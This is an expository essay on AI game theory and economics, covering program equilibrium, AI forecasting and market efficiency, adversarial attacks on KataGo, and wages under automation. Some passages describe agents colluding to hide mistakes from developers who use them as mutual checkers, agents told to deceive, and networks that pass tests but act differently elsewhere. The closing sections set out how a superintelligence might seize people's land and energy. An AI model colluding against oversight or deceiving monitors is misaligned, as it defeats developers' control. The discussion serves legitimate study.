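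Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. Anna's choice has no effect on her twin's, so she gains by defecting however likely her twin is to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that she takes it. Her choice is strong evidence of her twin's. If the two choices match with probability r, her expected payoff is 3r from cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r from defecting, so the theory recommends cooperating if r is above 5/7, about 71%.

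Philosophers have not settled this disagreement, and developers who run two copies of a model cannot assume that the copies will follow either theory. Different prompts and random word choices also make the copies' decisions less likely to match. Program equilibrium avoids the dispute. Anna's choice of program affects what Ben's program does, so a causal decision theorist can submit a program that cooperates.

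### Language models that write programs for games

Code is hard to analyse automatically. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Those that tried to analyse the code did so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly.

Language models can often predict how a program will behave by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it was not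 just recognising strategies by name. Models found strategies that used randomness harder to predict.

The researchers then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Afterwards, each agent saw its opponent's program and could rewrite its own. The researchers ran ten such contests for each pairing, with ten versions of each program.

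The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outperform them. In a simulation where agents with higher payoffs became more common, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the coin game.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents switched to simple rules similar to tit for tat, which respond to an opponent's past moves. The agents still adapted to the code they had read, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Because each program played ten rounds, it could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, so the experiment does not show that transparency caused the cooperation.

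### Strategies written in prose

Glass removed the programs altogether and wrote strategies as short documents. In each round, a player called the dictator either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies each played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of themselves. These were the scores of five of them, with each additional unit worth less than the one before:

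| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because every strategy except Generous took everything from it. The results did not depend much on which model made the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

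A population in which everyone is selfish is still a Nash equilibrium, because a single player who becomes more generous gets nothing back. The coalition and Chivalry also take from each other, although both are meant to support cooperation. The coalition takes from Generous because players who give to exploiters help them survive, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit Generous.

When Mirror meets its copy, its text allows either sharing or taking. The two Mirrors shared because the judge chose the friendlier reading, whereas a theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. The judge also applied every document faithfully, but a real agent could publish one document and follow another.

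Glass argues that the game rewards functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Causal reasoning recommends taking in each separate round, but a causal decision theorist choosing a document could also pick Mirror, since other players read the document and respond to it.

### How much the agents need to know

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is good for both players, but the people who employ them may want to prevent it. For example, a developer may have two AI agents check each other's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, then the agents cooperate by colluding to hide mistakes from the developer.

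Duclaux and colleagues studied how much agents must know about each other to collude in this way. They chose eight programs, including a length-limited FairBot, and worked out what happens when any two of them meet. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable if people have checked the definitions.

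With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, the programs had three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperated, and in another, both always defected. In the third, they cooperated with each other 61% of the time and had an average payoff of 1.5 each. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful programs became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation.

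Next, they gave each program only partial information about its opponent, as a probability for each program it might be facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. When programs required 80% confidence and the information reflected how their opponents behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold for cooperation was 0.14 when programs required 50% confidence, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

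These figures describe eight hand-picked programs and are not estimates for language models. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which is how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The study supports the more general point that developers who want agents to check each other should consider what the agents can learn about one another.

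### Reading a neural network

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes games between programs as a natural model of interactions between AI agents, because such agents could be more transparent to one another than people are. However, an agent may learn less from reading another's weights than from reading a short program. Even a neural network's developers cannot easily tell from its weights what it will do in every case, as a reader can from the text of the exact-copy program.

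An agent could run the other network instead, as in Oesterheld's method. It would need the other agent's prompt as well as its weights, and it would have to make the simulation indistinguishable from the real interaction. Programs in the mathematical model cannot tell whether they are inside a simulation, but a language-model agent might notice that a payment it made never reached the bank. Running a long task 19 times to make one decision could also cost more than the cooperation is worth.

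Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about an opponent's program can be useless. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses, the game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as one in which the players see nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. A player could make this kind of replacement with a network that behaves well on every test the opponent can run but differently elsewhere.

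An agent also has to know that the network it inspected is the one that will act. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer reads the programs and then runs them. Two companies might need a host they both trust, or their agents could hand the decision to a short program that both sides can read, as Kimi K2's agents did. Using a short program is more practical for simple exchanges, but it works only when such a program can make the decision well.

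The definition of a Nash equilibrium applies to AI agents unchanged, since a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between players who choose programs. The prediction that players will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma holds only if neither agent can respond to how the other decides and neither treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Anyone who predicts that transparency will make AI agents cooperate has to show that each can check what the other will actually do, and that they will settle on a cooperative equilibrium instead of one of the many others.

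## Market efficiency as a standard for superhuman judgment

People who cannot read an AI agent's code or follow its reasoning may still be able to draw conclusions about its mistakes. Economists do this with market prices. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to predict whether a price is too high or too low.

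### Prices with no predictable error

Let P be the price of an asset, X what it turns out to be worth, and I the information an observer has. The price is efficient relative to that observer if:

E[X − P | I] = 0

Suppose a share costs $100, and public information implies that it is equally likely to be worth $130 or $80. Its expected worth is $105, so buyers gain $5 on average, and their purchases push the price up to $105. The price will still turn out to be wrong by $25, but nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. This example leaves out the normal return that investors earn for waiting and taking risks.

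The economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the efficient market hypothesis in 1970. In the weak form, prices reflect only the information in past prices. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, and in the strong form, private information as well.

### Efficient agents

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky extends the idea to AI. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. The formula is the same, with the agent's estimate in place of the price. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But we should not expect to know in advance that it will overestimate the number by 10%, because it could follow our reasoning and lower its estimate.

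The argument has a short proof. Suppose the agent's information J includes everything in I, and its estimate is P = E[X | J]. The average of this estimate, given only what you know, is:

E[E[X | J] | I] = E[X | I]

Your expected value for the agent's estimate therefore equals your expected value for X, so the predictable error is zero. This requires the agent to have all your information and to draw the right conclusions from it, which includes correcting for the optimizer's curse. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must be able to consider any hypothesis that people can.

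An agent can be more accurate than you and still fall short of this standard, because you may be able to predict its errors. Suppose an AI system estimates that a bridge will cost $60 million and you estimate $70 million. Your errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10 million for the system and $30 million for you. With no other evidence, the best combined estimate gives the system's figure nine times the weight of yours and comes to $61 million. You should therefore expect the system's estimate to be about $1 million too low.

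An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. Suppose someone predicts that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will follow a plan that makes a million, and you think of a plan that would make two million. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to you, it will not follow the first plan unless you have misjudged one of the plans.

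Yudkowsky thinks most of us should treat a modern chess program this way, and conclude that a strange move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might still find a better move. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a similar case from the board game Go. In 2016, professional commentators thought the program AlphaGo had made a mistake on its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but the move later helped it win.

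### Why corporations do not qualify

Markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency, because pricing does not involve choosing between strategies. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million to set up a market that would produce a nuclear power plant design at least as good as any a person could propose.

Anyone who notices a wrong price can profit by trading on it, and those trades help to correct it. Someone who notices a bad decision often has no such opportunity. Yudkowsky observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, although many traders had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. They had no way to profit from correcting it. An investor can sometimes buy a company and replace its managers, but that is much harder than trading a few shares.

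Even a group of sensible traders can miss an easy gain. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. One takes $1 from Anna and gives $3 to Ben, and the other takes $1 from Ben and gives $3 to Anna. The two deals together would make each of them $2 richer, but unless Anna and Ben can agree to take both, each will refuse the deal that takes their own $1.

Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences, because people can often see how a corporation could do better by its own standards. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best plant design anyone can imagine by paying one under a well-written contract.

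### Is efficiency the right threshold?

A commenter on the page, apparently Paul Christiano, objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. He argued that AI systems are usually better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that becoming better in every way doesn't qualitatively change their economic value or the safety problem. He thought an idealised corporation was a better model for AI than an idealised human, and that many ways of aligning AI systems with human values would also work for organisations.

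Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, with market prices and game-playing programs as precedents. Assuming efficiency also gives people a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a highly capable AI will choose an option when a person can already see a better one. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

The objection is right that AI systems can be dangerous before they are better than people at everything. People can consider the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face serious without believing that those agents were. Yudkowsky's reply defends a narrower use of the concept, as a check on predictions about systems that are efficient. Using it this way requires knowing which systems are efficient.

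### A superhuman program that people can beat

Go programs seemed to be good candidates, since KataGo, the strongest one available to the public, was far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to see which moves it favoured. It then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, despite being trained with about 14% as much computation.

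The new program was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the program then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Letting KataGo examine ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, reduced the new program's win rate only to 72%.

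One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the recorded games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo therefore failed both tests relative to people who knew the trick. They could predict that it was overestimating its chances, and they could see better moves for it. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Until then, most players had good reason to think KataGo was efficient relative to them. An agent that hasn't changed can lose that status if people learn something new about it.

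KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The copy learned to beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games when the copy searched 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

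Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A copy with the same blind spot will not exploit a mistake. In a market, by contrast, outsiders can look for errors and profit from them. The later attackers also looked for errors in KataGo, but it learned to resist particular versions of the attack and did not learn the general idea, which beginners pick up easily.

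### AI forecasters, people and markets

Forecasting tests epistemic efficiency more directly. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Language models that rely only on what they learned in training forecast poorly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them any news or prices. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The paper also cites a 2025 study that found leading models systematically overconfident, which is a predictable error. If events to which a model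 assigns a 90% probability happen only 80% of the time, anyone who knows this can correct its forecasts.

Systems that search for news and combine several models do much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had acknowledged the same limitation.

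Newer contests also had close results. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, though its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points.

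Matching people's average accuracy does not make an AI system efficient relative to them, as the bridge example shows. Comparing AI forecasts with market prices is more revealing. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, compared 527 sets of forecasts with prediction market prices on the same questions. The market price was significantly more accurate than 442 of the sets. After correcting for the number of tests, no set was significantly more accurate than the market. Anyone who could see the price could therefore have improved most of these forecasts.

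The comparison was slightly unfair, because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters had seen one from ten days earlier. But many failed to make good use of even the older price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, and higher is better, the benchmark's own models had these results:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Models without the market price | 51.5 |
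| Models shown the older price | 68.1 |
| The older price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |

The best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored about 5.7 points above the copied price, and the superforecasters about 4.7 points above it.

Some AI developers say they can beat markets with real money. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio within a few months on the prediction market Kalshi, and that another developer turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. If these profits come from skill, the prices were not efficient relative to those systems. But people who lose money have less reason to publicise it, so a few reported successes are weak evidence of skill.

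Instrumental efficiency also depends on forecasts of what would happen under each available plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. An AI system that forecasts elections well may therefore be poor at choosing a policy. The experts the article consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

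### Beliefs that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a mathematical version of epistemic efficiency for a reasoner that is uncertain about logic and mathematics. Every day, the reasoner publishes a probability for each statement, and traders treat it as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process gradually proves statements. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to calculate each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

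For example, suppose the reasoner keeps assigning a 20% probability to each distant digit of π being 7 before anyone has calculated it. If about one such digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells a ticket for 20 cents each time, with a payout of $1 if the digit is 7, gains 10 cents on average. With careful limits on its bets, the trader could profit indefinitely. A logical inductor must therefore eventually lower its price to about 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalises this argument to any pattern in logic that an efficient method can identify.

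The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program simulates more and more traders each day and sets prices at which they can make almost no profit overall. It is far too slow to use, and the theorem does not establish how soon the program will learn a given pattern. The program may lose to a trader for a long time, provided the trader's total gains remain limited. Like the efficient market hypothesis, the theorem covers only beliefs, not the choice of actions.

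### When AI systems set the prices

Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could make prices less informative. When the price of wheat rises, a baker may infer that other traders have heard about a poor harvest. This works only if she roughly understands how their information affects the price. If the price comes from many AI systems reacting to one another in ways nobody can interpret, she can't tell what a rise means, even though the price may still contain the information. He expects some traders to leave the market as a result.

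He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. The scenario also shows that a price can be efficient without being informative, though economists often treat the two properties together. If the baker cannot tell whether the price of wheat is too high or too low, the price is efficient relative to her by the formula above, even if she learns nothing from it. Likewise, an AI system's advice could be free of errors that we can predict, and we could still learn very little from it about why it is right.

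We can apply the efficient market hypothesis to an AI system, and assume that we can't predict its errors, only in domains where someone has shown that it has the information we have and uses it correctly, even in situations an opponent has chosen to exploit its weaknesses. KataGo's defeats show that superhuman average performance is not enough evidence of this. Instrumental efficiency goes beyond what economists claim about markets, so relying on it also requires evidence that the system chooses plans at least as good as the best ones people can suggest.

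## Comparative advantage between humans and AI

An AI system that does every job better than people would not necessarily leave them without work. The reason comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is more efficient at producing everything. Each has a comparative advantage in the goods for which it gives up less of other things than its partner would.

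### Trading with a better worker

Suppose an AI system can write 12 reports or handle 4 customer calls in an hour, while Maria can write 1 report or handle 2 calls. The AI gives up 3 reports for each call it handles, but Maria gives up only half a report, so she has a comparative advantage in calls.

Without trade, each spends five hours on each task. With trade, Maria handles only calls and exchanges 8 of them for 8 reports, while the AI spends six hours on reports and four on calls:

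| | Reports | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| AI without trade | 60 | 20 |
| AI with trade | 64 | 24 |
| Maria without trade | 5 | 10 |
| Maria with trade | 8 | 12 |

Both end the day with more reports and more calls. Any exchange rate between half a report and three reports per call could benefit both, so Maria might receive anywhere from 1 to 6 reports for an hour's work. According to Econlib, the theory does not determine how the two sides divide the gains.

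### The ceiling on wages

The example assumes that the AI has only ten hours a day. Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour. Each copy handles four calls an hour, so a call costs 25 cents. Maria handles two calls an hour, so nobody will pay her more than 50 cents an hour for that work.

In general, if an hour of the AI's time costs c, and a person and the AI produce hᵢ and aᵢ units an hour at task i, the person's hourly wage w cannot stay above:

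w ≤ c × max(hᵢ/aᵢ)

The maximum is over all the tasks the person can do. Maria's ratio is 1/12 for reports and 1/2 for calls, so her comparative advantage is in calls. But if food and rent cost her $20 a day, she would have to work 40 hours a day to pay for them.

Here c is what the computing could earn in its best alternative use, which may be far more than the cost of electricity. If drug companies would pay $100 an hour for the same computing, Maria's ceiling rises to $50. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that for this reason people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people. His examples are a shortage of computing and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that without such a limit, people could keep a comparative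 advantage in a few tasks while their wages collapsed.

The ceiling on pay also matters only for work that AI can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for tasks with measurable results will fall towards the cost of computing, while pay for tasks that nobody can automate will rise with the economy's productivity. Workers who do those tasks could lose the higher pay as soon as someone found a way to measure their work.

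### Are people like horses?

Engines replaced most working horses, although horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect a better future for people:

- Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, whereas an AI might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists.
- People can use new technology to produce more, but a horse cannot drive a tractor.
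- People own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people provide, such as restaurant service.

The first reason does not remove the ceiling on Maria's pay. The AI in the example is 12 times as good as she is at reports and only twice as good at calls, but she still earns at most 50 cents. Critics also doubt the claim about horses, which, unlike engines, can find their own food and reproduce.

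New technology helps Maria only if it raises her output more than the AI's. Software that lets her handle four calls an hour raises her ceiling to $1, but if it also doubles the AI's output, her ceiling stays at 50 cents. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if the prices of what they make fall faster than their output rises.

His third reason is stronger, because an AI cannot replace a person if customers are paying for a human. People still watch human chess players, although programs play much better. It is hard to say how many people could earn a living this way. Tabarrok himself worries that people might come to spend most of their income on things only AI can make, such as status goods in virtual worlds.

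His critics mainly object that comparative advantage arguments usually treat the number of workers as fixed, whereas the owner of an AI system can start another copy in minutes. People also need energy and land that have other uses. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI system that does better work needs only 10 watts, the energy that keeps one person alive could run ten such systems, and their owner could outbid that person for it.

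Whether this happens depends partly on how much valuable work there is for the copies to do. Garicano (2025) argues in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that AI will displace people as engines displaced horses only if three conditions hold together: AI can work without human involvement, there is more computing than problems to use it on, and turning people's needs into new, well-defined problems costs too much. For example, suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80% of them, so a prepared problem is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs will keep preparing more until all the computing is in use, and computing will earn the remaining 50 cents per problem. If preparation costs 80 cents or more, they stop, computing can become free, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

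### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run if AI can do all economically valuable work. The amount of task i that the economy completes is:

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Qᵢ/αᵢ

Lᵢ is the human labour spent on the task, Qᵢ is the computing spent on it, and αᵢ is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that every αᵢ eventually becomes finite and that total computing, Q, grows without limit. He includes physical work by counting the energy machines need as part of Q. He represents patients' preference for a human therapist as a high αᵢ, since he thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch.

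He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. He calls other work, such as hospitality, supplementary. All bottlenecks end up using AI, because computing grows and the supply of human labour does not, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back growth. People may still share this work with AI, as in the example, where the AI handles some calls itself.

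Once this happens, an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEUₛ × Hₛ)

A person with skill s earns a wage of A × CEUₛ. A is the output from one more unit of computing, and CEUₛ (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to replace that person at whichever of their tasks takes the most computing. The AI needs half an hour to do an hour of Maria's calls, so if A is $1 per AI-hour, she earns 50 cents an hour. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates may earn less than this formula gives, but never more, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to replace them.

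Wages then stop rising while the economy keeps growing. If everyone's combined work is equivalent to 100 units of computing, workers receive half of total income when there are 100 units of computing and 1% when there are 9,900.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI automated any work. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore already be earning at least their old wages. The average wage could be fifty cents only if prices had fallen so far that fifty cents bought at least as much as the average wage did before AI.

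This proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If the zone also needs land and energy, its workers have to compete with AI companies for them. The argument then guarantees only that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources will not fall, so people who own nothing but their labour could become poorer. Restrepo thinks such losses would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and land.

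Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that the proof starts from an economy without AI, not from today's partly automated one, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to change how workers are paid. They also doubt that computing will keep growing as it has, because chips are improving more slowly.

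Limited computing would help workers keep a share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people could keep doing essential physical work indefinitely if computing stops growing or if AI can never do that work. The paper describes Restrepo as assuming that all tasks take the same amount of computing to automate, but he allows that amount, αᵢ, to differ between tasks. The paper's result differs from his because it drops one of his two main assumptions, either that computing keeps growing or that AI can eventually do all essential work.

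### Workers whom AI replaces and workers who build it

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that AI can do only some people's work and that people have to build AI. Their model has three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, such as translators, in their present jobs. The second group, such as machine-learning engineers, builds AI but also works in the rest of the economy. The third group, such as nurses, doesn't build AI and does work that AI can't replace.

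Replaceable workers must accept the price of the AI that does the same job, so their wage falls as AI becomes more productive. In one of Jackson and Kanik's illustrations, all three groups are the same size and earn the same wage at first, and replaceable workers can move into building AI. Their equations imply these changes by the time all of them have moved:

| | Change in wage |
|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | −45% |
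| AI builders | +65% |
| Other workers | +10% |

Total output also rises by 10%. After that, all wages grow with total output, but AI productivity has to increase another sixfold before the replaceable workers regain their original wage. If these workers cannot help build AI, their wage keeps falling.

Since total output rises, a tax on AI builders could compensate the replaceable workers and still leave everyone better off. Replaceable workers who retrained as builders would earn more. But during the transition, retraining would not narrow the wage gap between the two groups, because AI production would expand until the gap was as wide as before.

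The third group's wages keep up with the economy only because Jackson and Kanik assume that AI cannot do the group's work. If Restrepo is right that AI will eventually do it, the cost of computing will limit this group's wages too.

### Would a superintelligence trade with people?

Some people infer from comparative advantage that a superintelligence would rather trade with people than displace them. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument in which people are to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as ants are to people. The AGI might still keep people around, because its own time would always have other uses. They suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of this argument. But the model assumes a competitive market that pays workers for what they contribute, so it does not show that an AGI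 would choose such a market.

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading. It assumes both sides keep what they own, so it does not cover what one side could gain by taking the other's resources. In the earlier example, the AI gains 4 reports and 4 calls a day by trading with Maria. If the land and energy that support her could run one more copy of the AI, it would gain 60 reports and 20 calls a day by taking them. As described earlier, an agent with almost any goal might have a use for such resources.

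MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that Europeans sometimes gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, because the land could be worth more to them than its inhabitants' labour. Likewise, a superintelligence might get more from using the sunlight that reaches Earth than from anything people could offer in return for it. That sunlight is only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but a superintelligence would still lose something by giving it up. MIRI compares asking it to do so with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77.

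Defenders of the trade argument can reply that taking what people own also has drawbacks for an AI if people can resist, or if other AI systems enforce everyone's property rights. This is a good reply, but it relies on enforcement to protect people, and the gains from trade add only a small incentive. A superintelligence that cared about people would not need that incentive. MIRI estimates that keeping every human body running takes about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

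### The first welfare theorem

Even with secure property rights, trade involving AI systems may not serve people well. The usual theoretical case for markets is the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and nobody can influence prices, is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome can still leave some people with wages too low to live on.

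The theorem takes for granted that people choose for themselves and that machines are only tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, proves a version for economies in which AI systems act with some autonomy. It has seven main conditions, which in simplified form are:

- A rule settles in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
- Rights that affect people's welfare have a price, an assigned owner or legal protection.
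- An AI system that acts for someone chooses what she would choose, or a suitable charge corrects its choices.
- Nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or preferences without compensating them or being subject to rules about it.
- Prices reflect the quality and origin of goods and who is liable for them.
- No buyer or seller can influence prices.
- A small change in what someone buys could always make them slightly better off.

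Perrier gives examples in which the third, fourth and fifth conditions fail. A shopping agent may have learned its owner's tastes imperfectly, a company may use AI to change what its customers want, or AI may produce fake certificates that buyers cannot tell from real ones. Economists already knew about these kinds of failure, but Perrier expects AI to make them more common and larger in scale. When a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

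Perrier also shows that the loss the shopping agent can cause is limited. If the agent's valuation of every affordable option is within $5 of its owner's, the option it chooses is worth at most $10 less to her than her best one. Suppose she values one hotel at $100 and another at $91, and the agent values them at $95 and $96. It books the second, which is worth $9 less to her.

Comparative advantage applies unchanged as a rule for dividing work between people and AI systems when both keep their own resources. The prediction that people will earn a good living requires evidence that computing will stay scarce enough to keep the wage ceiling high, or that people will keep valuable work that AI cannot do. The argument that a superintelligence would trade with people instead of displacing them also requires evidence that someone could enforce people's property rights against it. The first welfare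 theorem applies to markets with autonomous AI systems only if Perrier's conditions hold, including that AI agents serve the people they act for and do not manipulate others.
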